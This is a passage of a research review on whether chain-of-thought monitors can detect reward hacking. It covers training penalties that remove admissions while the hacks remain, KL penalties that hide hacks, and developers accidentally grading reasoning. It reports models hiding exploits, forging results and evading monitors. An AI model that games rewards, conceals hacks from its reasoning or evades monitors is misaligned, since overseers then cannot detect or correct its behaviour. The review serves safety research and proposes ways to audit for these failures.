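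On the length task, the intervention score probably understates how monitorable the larger gpt-oss model and Nemotron were. The score depends partly on the true negative rate on answers that stayed within the limit. When the hack rate rounds to 1.00, at most about two of the 400 answers in a run stayed within it, and if the monitor flags them, the whole score drops to zero. The reward-intent score hardly depends on those few answers. It was between 0.30 and 0.34 for all three models and varied little between seeds.

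On coding, gpt-oss-20b runs with the same data, reward and starting model scored differently. A spread of 0.27 around a mean of 0.27 means that at least one run scored above 0.4 and at least one scored about 0.1 or lower. A developer who trained once and found fairly monitorable reasoning could not assume that a second run would produce it again.

The stronger monitor raised the average intervention score by only 0.09. It helped on the length task by detecting reasoning that listed too many topics for a short answer, and on the coding task by finding errors in draft programs. It caught no more hacks than the weaker monitor on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which model had written an answer.

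### What the models wrote

In the length task, some answers were three times longer than the limit while the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. In the coding task, the two gpt-oss models were more monitorable in runs where they still drafted the program in their reasoning, since the monitor could check the draft. In other coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which explains much of the variation between seeds.

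To test whether the reasoning still affected the output, Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning to the original model, which had never trained on the misspecified reward, and had that model write the output. On the length task, the output exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases. The reasoning was therefore enough to produce an overlong answer, even though it included statements about being brief. Long lists of topics are a likely cause.

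In the judging task, the original model hacked in 75% to 93% of cases, often by copying a score that was already at the end of the reasoning. The monitor could see this score too, but nothing in the text indicated that Gemini's name was the reason for it. On coding, the original model hacked in only 26% to 36% of cases, well below the rate of the trained models. Some of the coding reasoning was too short to convey anything, and in other cases the original model ignored it and worked out its own solution.

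### Training without the word limit in the prompt

The prompts asked for the opposite of what the reward favoured, and this contradiction might have caused the low scores. Yan and Hewitt tested this on the length task by removing the word limit from the prompt and keeping the reward for exceeding it.

| Model | Hack rate without the limit | Intervention g-mean², with limit → without | Reward-intent g-mean², with limit → without |
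|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.00 | 0.31 → 0.15 | 0.30 → 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.51 |
| Nemotron | 0.66 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.31 → 0.05 |

Two of the three models became harder to monitor, so scores can be low even when the reward does not contradict the prompt. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, listed more topics in its reasoning, which the monitor took as a sign of a long answer. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain its higher score, because gpt-oss-20b wrote slightly more (250 words on average, compared with 236) and scored much lower.

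This matters for ordinary training because a prompt seldom states the exact property that a flawed reward favours. However, the evidence comes from one task, and an overlong answer is a mild hack when the prompt does not ask for a short one.

### Loan decisions based on nationality

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in the loan experiment that later inspired the vestigial reasoning hypothesis. They warn that the work is preliminary, incomplete and below the standard of a publication. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess whether an applicant was likely to repay a loan, but in the main version they rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

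The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps, but it never gave nationality as a reason in its chain of thought. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% afterwards, usually in a summary of the application. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, the model described a $1,090 shortfall as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

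Arditi and colleagues tested whether the decision depended on this text by taking 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality and switching the nationality in the prompt while keeping the reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. That fell to 75% when the model could add to its reasoning before deciding, and to 37% when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue. So the finished reasoning largely determined the recommendation, but the recommendation often changed when the model had to rewrite the second half.

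A commenter on the post argued that the model first decides based on nationality, then uses its own argument as a convenient record of the decision. On this view, the model depends on the argument only temporarily, and longer or more varied training would teach it to rely only on the nationality in the prompt. Nobody in the discussion tested this prediction, but repeating the swap at later checkpoints would test it.

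The researchers also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned all but one, and the share of responses that used the relevant attribute as a reason changed only modestly. The direction of the change followed a pattern that was visible before training. They measured it with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the reasoning used the attribute, and whether the decision matched the rule. Suppose that 20 of 100 responses use the attribute and 15 of those match the rule, while 35 of the other 80 match it. Then

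φ = (15 × 45 − 5 × 35) / √(20 × 80 × 50 × 50) = 0.25.

Use of the attribute tended to rise after a positive value and fall after a negative one. V(c) − V̄ predicts this, since reasoning that uses the attribute earns the reward 75% of the time in this example and other reasoning only 44%. This is one of the few measurements at a single checkpoint that help forecast a change in the reasoning, but a developer would need to know the hidden rule to calculate it.

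The study covers one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender. The judge's standard was also lenient. When the rule was to approve applicants with negative net income, the model described small surpluses as worrying and small deficits as harmless, and the judge credited it with using net income. The judge read one response at a time, so it could not detect the inconsistency.

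### Hacks that appear in the reasoning

Other models do discuss their exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, with a command line and files, that they could complete properly or by taking a shortcut. Depending on the model, 0% to 13.9% of runs exploited a weakness, and in 72% of the runs with an exploit, the chain of thought contained an explicit rationale for it.

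A model can explain its actions in its chain of thought without admitting that it cheated. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission, noticed that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". A monitor that looks only for admissions might miss this, though one given the required steps might catch it.

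Two differences may explain why these hacks were more visible than those in the other studies. An agent that has to inspect a script, find a weakness and forge several files probably needs to plan in writing, whereas a model can favour one nationality without any plan. The agents also found their opportunities in files they had just read, and models readily discuss text in their context. Yan and Hewitt's models had learned over many training steps what the reward favoured, and nothing in the prompt revealed it. If further training made an exploit habitual, an agent would no longer have to discover it, and the discovery might disappear from its reasoning too. The benchmark can't test this because it measures finished models.

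### Did monitorability fall?

Yan and Hewitt describe training curves in which the hack rate rises while the monitorability score remains low. They say in their title that reward misspecification "degrades" monitorability, which suggests that the score was higher before, but they report no such fall.

Much of what was measured could not have started high. Before training, the two copies of a model are identical, so the monitor can do no better than flag at random, and its reward-intent score cannot exceed 0.25. All three models ended the length task above 0.25, so their reasoning had become somewhat more informative about which reward they had trained on. The intervention score has no meaningful starting value, because p₁ equals p₀ and R is zero. The controls hardly ever hack, so they cannot provide a baseline for detecting hacks either.

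The amount of undetected hacking grew. With a hack rate of 0.87 and 82% of hacks missed, roughly 70% of the outputs were hacks that the monitor did not flag. To test for a real decline, researchers could measure how often the monitor flags, from the reasoning, the few answers that break the word limit before training, and compare that with the rate after training.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did measure disclosure before and after. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, most of which contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for choosing it. These are the averages over five kinds of cue, without the extra training that they designed to encourage disclosure:

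| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the cue | 10% | 99% |
| Share of those in which the reasoning admits it | 8% | 11% |
| All answers that follow the cue without admitting it | 9% | 88% |

The admission rate barely changed, so the first measurement remained accurate, but it did not indicate that undetected hacks would become almost ten times as common. The last row shows the danger much better. Even a low admission rate is useful because, as Turpin and colleagues point out, catching one hack makes it easier to find others. At an admission rate of 11%, someone who read 50 hacked responses would almost certainly find an admission, if admissions are independent.

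There is less evidence of an actual decline under a flawed reward. Detection fell across OLMo's reward-hacking checkpoints, but that test concerned stray remarks in the prompt, not the hacks. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) report that a small monitor made more mistakes as training continued. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for complying with harmful requests, or for always recommending one kind of option, such as an immediate payoff, and then tested it with instructions to do the opposite.

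Over ten rounds of training, the model followed these instructions less and less, and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what it did. In one response, it argued that a racist essay would do good by making people angry enough to oppose racism. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, because the written reasoning may accurately record a biased process. They used the original Llama model as the monitor and counted the cases where it flagged a violation when shown only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The count rose in all five of their settings.

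A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases at any stage, with no upward trend. Each experiment ran only once. Under the main prompt, the model also had to give its preferred answer before working through the instructions, which makes justification after the fact more likely. With stricter instructions, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

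The count is also hard to interpret because the model broke its instructions more often as training went on. If the monitor misjudged 3 out of 10 violations early on and 15 out of 50 later, its mistakes would increase fivefold while its error rate stayed at 30%. Dividing the count by the number of violations in each round would show whether the reasoning had become more misleading or the monitor had only had more violations to judge.

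## What happens when training acts on the chain of thought itself?

Some chains of thought reveal reward hacking. Developers can try to stop it by running a monitor during training and subtracting reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. The model may then cheat less, or it may keep cheating but stop writing about it, which researchers call obfuscated reward hacking.

Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the earlier evidence in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for what a monitor reads can suppress the visible evidence of a behaviour faster than the behaviour itself. MacDermott and colleagues found that such incentives can lower monitorability even after controlling for accuracy, so the loss is not just a by-product of changes in how well the model does its task. Xiong and colleagues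 describe the literature similarly, as do Yan and Hewitt.

### Direct and indirect pressure

Optimization pressure is the push from a training objective to change the model's reasoning text. The pressure is direct when the reward depends on the text itself, for example when a monitor penalizes it.

A penalty on length is direct pressure too, although it has nothing to do with cheating. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS 120B to reason more briefly. A second model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and on whether a person could follow it. The score is the geometric mean of the two ratings:

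| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (maths) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The losses were small but had not stopped by step 200. They were largest on GPQA-Diamond, the test closest to the training questions. The ratings measure missing or unclear steps and do not show whether the model would still disclose a hack.

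Training can also change the reasoning indirectly, when only the output is graded. Yan and Hewitt point out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output. If a developer penalises answers that mention a certain subject, the shared weights may lead the model to stop mentioning it in its reasoning too, even though no reward depended on the reasoning. According to Zhou and Tao, Hadida and colleagues found that obfuscation learned from supervising only the output can carry over to other tasks.

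Training pressure on the chain of thought makes it less informative in some cases but not others. Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a way to predict which, summarised in a June 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They divide the reward into a part for the output and a part for the chain of thought. The two parts conflict if a chain of thought that scores well cannot describe the computation needed to produce a high-scoring output. For example, a penalty for describing hacks conflicts with a reward that the model can earn only by hacking. There is less conflict if the model can also earn the reward by solving the problem, because an honest solution satisfies both parts. The same penalty could therefore be fairly harmless on easy problems but harmful on ones the model cannot solve.

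### How a penalty can remove the admission and leave the hack

A short calculation, with numbers invented for this report, shows how this can happen. It starts from the usual objective for training with a KL penalty, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model.

Let c be the reasoning, o the output, and π₀(c, o) the probability that the starting model writes both. If only the output earns a reward r(o), training tries to maximise

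E[r(o)] − β × KL(π, π₀).

The best possible policy (the model's probabilities after training) is

π*(c, o) = π₀(c, o) × exp(r(o)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows because the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), which is largest when π and π* are the same.

The factor exp(r(o)/β) depends only on the output. All the chains of thought that lead to a given output are therefore multiplied by the same number, and their relative frequencies do not change:

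π*(c | o) = π₀(c | o).

Training can make a hack far more common, but the share of hacks that the reasoning states stays where it started.

Now suppose a monitor subtracts λ from the reward whenever the reasoning states the hack. This multiplies the probability of those texts by a further exp(−λ/β). For example, suppose 1% of the starting model's reasoning texts state the hack, and the model hacks after 90% of these and 5% of the rest. A hack earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Let exp(1/β) be 100 and λ/β be 3, which makes the penalty about two thirds of the reward for hacking.

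| Reasoning and output | Starting share | Weight with the reward | Weight with reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the hack and hacks | 0.0090 | 0.900 | 0.045 |
| States the hack, does not hack | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Does not state it, but hacks | 0.0495 | 4.950 | 4.950 |
| Does not state it, does not hack | 0.9405 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Total | 1 | 6.79 | 5.94 |

Dividing each weight by its column total gives the probabilities after training:

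| | Start | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that hack | 6% | 86% | 84% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning states | 15% | 15% | 0.9% |
| Responses that the monitor flags | 1% | 13% | 0.8% |
| Hacks that the monitor misses, share of all outputs | 5% | 73% | 83% |

The penalty cuts the number of flags by 94% and the hack rate by two percentage points. A heavier penalty would not help. Even an infinite one would leave the hack rate at 84%, because most hacks already followed reasoning that didn't mention them, and the penalty doesn't affect those hacks.

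This result depends on the model being able to hack without writing about it. Suppose the hack is so complicated that the model carries it out after only 0.01% of the reasoning texts that don't state it. With the other numbers unchanged, the reward alone raises the hack rate to 48%, and the penalty lowers it to 5%. The reasoning still states 82% of the remaining hacks, so the monitor works as the developer intended. Similarly, UK AISI cites work by Emmons and colleagues which found that models had more trouble evading monitors when an exploit was difficult enough to require reasoning.

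Real training does not reach the ideal policy, and how close it gets depends on which texts the model samples. The calculation also ignores generalisation between texts. When training makes one way of describing a hack less likely, it also changes the probabilities of similar texts. This could reduce hacking itself or remove other useful warnings.

Some evidence supports the prediction about rewards on the output alone. In the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, nearly every answer came to follow the misleading cue, but the admission rate barely changed. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where outcome-based training made a model exploit a spurious signal more often but did not make it more likely to say so.

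### A KL penalty can also hide a hack

The KL penalty itself puts pressure on the reasoning. Developers use it partly to keep the model's text readable, but it usually applies to every token, including those in the chain of thought. For each token, the charge is roughly

β × (log π − log π₀),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to that token. If the reference model would hardly ever write that it plans to exploit the tests, writing this becomes expensive.

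Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, came across this effect while using open models to reproduce an Anthropic experiment. (Their project released the reward-hacking checkpoints of OLMo and GPT-OSS.) They gave the models programming problems in an environment with three known weaknesses. In the system prompt, they described the weaknesses, told the model not to exploit them, and stressed that its reasoning must be faithful to its output. Passing the tests earned four times the reward for formatting the reasoning correctly. The models learned to hack anyway. In both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter OLMo models, the reasoning concealed the hack more often with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.02 than without one. The smaller model hacked at similar rates in both runs, so more hacking alone does not explain the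 difference. With only one run per setting, the researchers did not firmly claim that the penalty was responsible.

The same three researchers followed this up in UK AISI's June post, which they call preliminary. The models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems honestly, so hacking was almost the only way to earn the main reward. A language model compared each chain of thought with the output and labelled it unfaithful if the two did not match, either because the trained model hacked without mentioning it or because it discussed hacking and then did not hack. This comparison measures a narrower property than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, and one closer to disclosure.

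| Training condition | Result |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B, KL penalty against none | Less faithful with the penalty in all three seeds |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, no KL penalty | About 70% unfaithful |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, KL penalty | Close to 100% unfaithful |
| KL penalty on the output tokens only | Unfaithfulness roughly halved |
| Small penalty for unfaithful reasoning added | Close to 100% faithful |

The KL penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the total loss (the quantity that training minimises). Golechha and colleagues think the model would have described the hacks if the penalty had not made the tokens describing them less likely. They also considered whether the model had memorised three hacks that worked everywhere and no longer needed to reason about them. Memorisation alone would not explain why OLMo disclosed the hacks when trained without the penalty.

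### Does the derivation fit these results?

The calculation is consistent with the main comparison in one respect. With any KL weight above zero, the ideal policy keeps the starting model's reasoning for each output, which may explain why a small KL penalty had a large effect. Without the penalty, every policy that always earns the reward is equally good. Training can then produce reasoning that openly describes the hack, as it mostly did for OLMo, or reasoning that leaves it out, as it often did for Qwen.

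The agreement has not been properly tested, though. Under the derivation, the share of hacks that are disclosed should match the starting model's share, which UK AISI's post does not report. Researchers could measure that share by sampling enough responses from the starting model to find some of its rare hacks and checking how many of them its reasoning mentioned.

The result for the penalty on output tokens fits less well. The full KL penalty is the sum of two parts, one for changing the reasoning and one for changing which outputs follow a given text:

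KL(c, o) = KL(c) + average KL(o | c).

Removing the first part leaves the model free to choose any reasoning. In the example above, the ideal policy would then state the hack every time, because the starting model usually hacks after stating it, so the output needs little change. UK AISI found only about half of this improvement. One possible reason is that training stops favouring openly stating the hack once the model hacks after nearly any reasoning, as in the word-limit example in the previous section.

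Anwar and colleagues explain that keeping the second part, the penalty on the output given the reasoning, discourages the model from changing what its chains of thought mean. If a penalty covered only the overall mix of outputs, the model could keep that mix the same while changing what individual chains of thought lead to, so text that used to precede honest code might now precede a hack. Penalizing the output given the reasoning still lets the model choose different reasoning, so its overall behaviour can change.

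A KL penalty is evidently not the only cause of undisclosed hacking. For one set of runs in the March post, Golechha and colleagues fixed the KL weight at zero and trained models on synthetic documents about the three hacks before reinforcement learning. In a variant that also described the hacks in the prompt, OLMo-32B hacked without mentioning it. The researchers detected mentions by searching for hacking-related words, which can miss indirect descriptions.

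### Would this happen outside the experiment?

UK AISI's researchers expect the effect when the training environment contains a weakness, the model can exploit it without reasoning in writing, and something such as a KL penalty pulls the reasoning back towards its original form. If the hack requires written reasoning, they expect the reward for hacking to outweigh the penalty and keep the hack visible.

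The second condition is easy to meet. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini could almost always find the known exploits in several test environments without any reasoning. This shows what the models can do when tested for it, but they might not do it unprompted. The third condition is harder to assess. According to UK AISI, DeepSeek and Kimi include a KL penalty or something equivalent, while the developers of DAPO, the variant of GRPO used in the experiment, recommend leaving it out. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish enough detail to tell whether they use one.

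The experiment was also unusually favourable to hidden hacking, since the same three easy hacks worked on every problem. Larger models in more varied environments might behave differently. Even so, the result weakens the common assurance that no reward depends on the chain of thought, because this can be true while a KL penalty shapes every token of it. UK AISI argues that companies claiming not to optimise the chain of thought should also report such implicit rewards. Other possible implicit rewards it lists include terms that adjust the randomness of each token, and on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match another model's probabilities on text that the first model wrote.

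Without the KL penalty, the reasoning may drift into text that people cannot read. Dropping the penalty might also remove a check on hacking. In the calculation above, a heavier penalty with exp(1/β) = 10 would hold the hack rate at 38%. But this protection is unreliable in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 when training a Llama model to score well with a weaker judge, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

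Disclosure may also have a drawback. In UK AISI's runs, the models that openly reasoned about their hacks gave misaligned responses about three times as often on separate tests. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons about cheating may absorb the cheating more deeply than one that has only memorised a trick. The comparison involves few models, but it is reason enough for developers not to treat more candid reasoning as a sign of a safer model.

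### What does a falling flag rate mean?

Leaving false alarms aside, the share of responses that a monitor flags is

flag rate = hack rate × share of hacks disclosed.

A developer who sees only the flag rate cannot work out how often the model hacks or how often it discloses its hacks. In the calculation above, the penalised model hacked 84% of the time and disclosed 0.9% of its hacks, which gives a flag rate of 0.8%. A model that hacked 5% of the time and disclosed 15% of its hacks would have the same flag rate.

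Zhou and Tao found this ambiguity in training runs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems, with a reward for passing one visible test. Hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, checked whether the program worked. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since the main hack in this environment required no reasoning. One monitor checked at five points in the text and the other at only one. A high score from these monitors reduced the reward.

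| Monitor | Median score at the end | Hack rate in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0 in every run | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| One point | 0 in every run | 9%, 13%, 93% |

Within each row, the runs differed only in their random seed. The average scores were no better a guide to hacking than the medians. With the single-point monitor, the run that hacked 93% of the time had a lower average score than the two that hacked much less. A reference run without a monitor ended up hacking 98% of the time, so the penalty may have helped in three of the six runs, but it was impossible to tell which three from the monitors' scores.

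Testing the monitors beforehand did not prevent this. Before training, Zhou and Tao compared hacked solutions with honest ones, and each monitor rated the hacked one as more suspicious about three times in four. A third monitor, which read the model's activations, did slightly better on this check but failed during training because it read a different position in the text from the one where it had worked. Its score was almost zero from the first recorded step, yet all three runs with it ended with hack rates of at least 95%, so a low score can also mean that the monitor is broken.

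In a more extreme case, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible tests while evading a monitor, and picked a checkpoint at which it did both. The model hacked in 86.3% of responses, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. It also flagged 2.9% of the other responses, so a flagged response was slightly less likely to be a hack than an unflagged one. Because the researchers chose this checkpoint for its concealment, the result shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't show how often it happens.

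The remedy is to measure behaviour without using the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* does this in a code-repair experiment, plotting the hack rate separately from the share of chains of thought that mention the hack. The pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests, and this gap exposed the hacking whether or not the chain of thought mentioned it.

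Developers who lack hidden tests can still distinguish the two models with a flag rate of 0.8% by auditing a small random sample of outputs. Ten outputs from the model that hacks 84% of the time would almost certainly include a hack. For the model that hacks 5% of the time, a reviewer would need 59 outputs for a 95% chance of finding a hack. The sample must include responses that the monitor did not flag, and the reviewer must be able to recognise a hack from the output alone.

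## What have AI developers found in their own training runs?

In the experiments on grading the chain of thought, researchers graded it deliberately, mostly in small open models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so by accident while training commercial models. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though the company is fairly confident that its graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. These training runs are much larger than those in the experiments, but the companies publish only part of the evidence.

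### Anthropic's reward code could read the reasoning

Anthropic's policy is not to train on the chain of thought. In December 2025, it revised the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, to clarify that it had continued this practice (Anthropic, 2025). Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a technical error that had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error occurred only in office tasks, tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

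Exposing the reasoning to a reward system does not always create pressure to change it. A reward program that extracts only the final number from a response gives the same reward whatever the reasoning contains. A preference model, which scores how good a response looks, may give higher scores to reasoning that sounds careful or harmless. Anthropic says preference models received the reasoning in some cases, and that it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

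*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier incidents. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Before that, graders had seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid showing it to them. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the small Opus 4.6 error.

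The exposure continued in later models. According to a summary on the investor site Webull, Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. Because 2.7% is a minimum, the problem may not have become smaller.

Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic relied little on monitoring the chain of thought when it assessed the risk of its models. Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It claims only that if the reasoning text leaves out some information, the model is probably not using the text to reason about that information. Any reasoning about it then has to fit within single forward passes, which limits how sophisticated it can be.

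Some of the evidence for this claim comes from a paraphrasing test. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a reworded version, and performance did not drop, so the model was not relying on a hidden code in the wording. But the test can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out. Letting a preference model read the reasoning is also more likely to lead to omissions than to a hidden code.

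### How easily can a developer catch the error?

Redwood suggests that someone could have found the larger error by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. The chance that n random samples include at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the share affected:

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
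|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 2.7% (minimum for Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, discussed below) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's target) | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the small error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Someone who read a hundred samples would therefore almost certainly have caught the 8% error, provided they knew that reasoning was not supposed to be there. They would probably have missed an error at the rate Anthropic now aims for.

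Redwood proposes an automatic test, which scales better. A developer would take recorded attempts, change only the chain of thought, and rerun the reward function. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the chain of thought is affecting it. Because the fault lies in the code of particular environments, a developer could test every environment before training instead of relying on a random sample to include the faulty ones. Redwood guesses that a process for catching most faulty environments would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

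### OpenAI's graders had seen it too

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of this pressure, partly because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake, so the models' candor had not been a reliable sign that graders never saw their reasoning.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's disclosure, which OpenAI shared with Redwood before publishing. In some training runs, the language models that graded transcripts for the reward could see the chain of thought. OpenAI found this by building a system that detects such access automatically and running it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking,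 the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (the full records of the model's attempts).

OpenAI looked for damage in several ways and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Guan and colleagues' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, putting pressure on the chain of thought did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

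### What the tests could have missed

Redwood largely agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining 20% comes mainly from effects too rare or too weak for these tests to detect.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader gave lower scores only in those cases. Those cases would make up 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high. Over a long run, the model could learn to leave the goal out while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability score would hardly change, because it comes from tests of other behaviour. Someone would need to read about 3,000 chains of thought from the affected tasks to have a 95% chance of finding even one such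 mention before it disappeared.

Redwood puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%. If it did happen, Redwood expects the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence that the model had misaligned goals, and later models trained on its output might inherit the problem.

A weak effect spread over many samples could also escape notice. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases just because of their prompts, so comparing graders could miss a further 1% caused by reading the chain of thought. One percent of 1.5% is 0.015% of the training. If the whole run produced ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, that would be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood says that even this fraction may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. This comparison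 with published studies assumes that a small influence on many samples has the same effect as a large influence on proportionately fewer, which nobody has established for models of this size.

Redwood asks for a more sensitive measurement: the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. It also wants OpenAI to repeat its pressure experiments on rare statements, such as admissions of misaligned goals, since training may remove these at a different speed. OpenAI did not disclose the total amount of reinforcement learning because it regards the figure as commercially sensitive. It added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but Redwood says the post would still not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had chosen its evidence selectively.

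### Why a constant score is not enough

OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error, so it could compare the affected run with what would have happened otherwise. The other evidence lacks this comparison. Suppose a model's monitorability is 0.60 both before and after an affected stage, but would have risen to 0.66 without the error. A before-and-after comparison would miss this 0.06 loss. This could realistically happen, because Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability often rises during reinforcement learning. A repeated run would reveal the missing gain, although with one run of each kind, random variation could produce or hide a small difference.

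Comparisons between released models are even weaker evidence. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier Claude models. Anthropic treats this as a modest but notable increase in control over the chain of thought. Exposure to reward code may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, was trained with the same error, so it cannot serve as an unexposed comparison.

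A difference between two releases is still useful to know about because anyone monitoring the new model has to use the reasoning it writes. Finding the cause would take a controlled rerun like the one Jin and colleagues did. Only the developer can do this, and it is expensive for the largest models.

### Other ways the reasoning can change

Fixing the graders may not be enough. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models, and that accidental grading is not the main reason. He thinks Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer, so training that affects the answer also shapes the reasoning. This is the indirect pressure Yan and Hewitt warn about.

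Models can also inherit habits from earlier ones. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from still earlier models. According to Anthropic, this line goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood raises the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes fine-tunes new models on the output of old ones. A training run without chain-of-thought grading can therefore start with reasoning shaped by earlier grading.

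Redwood expects that accidentally grading a model's chain of thought mainly makes the model less likely to write down reasoning it could leave out. It expects less effect on how much the model needs to write down, which falls as the model becomes able to do more in a single forward pass.

### Controllability as an early warning

These changes can occur without deliberate concealment. A model that could also control its reasoning at will might hide something from a monitor on purpose, and OpenAI tracks this ability separately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* defines controllability as the share of chains of thought that comply with an instruction about the chain of thought itself. Its test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks that combine problems from established benchmarks with instructions such as writing only in lowercase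 or avoiding certain relevant words.

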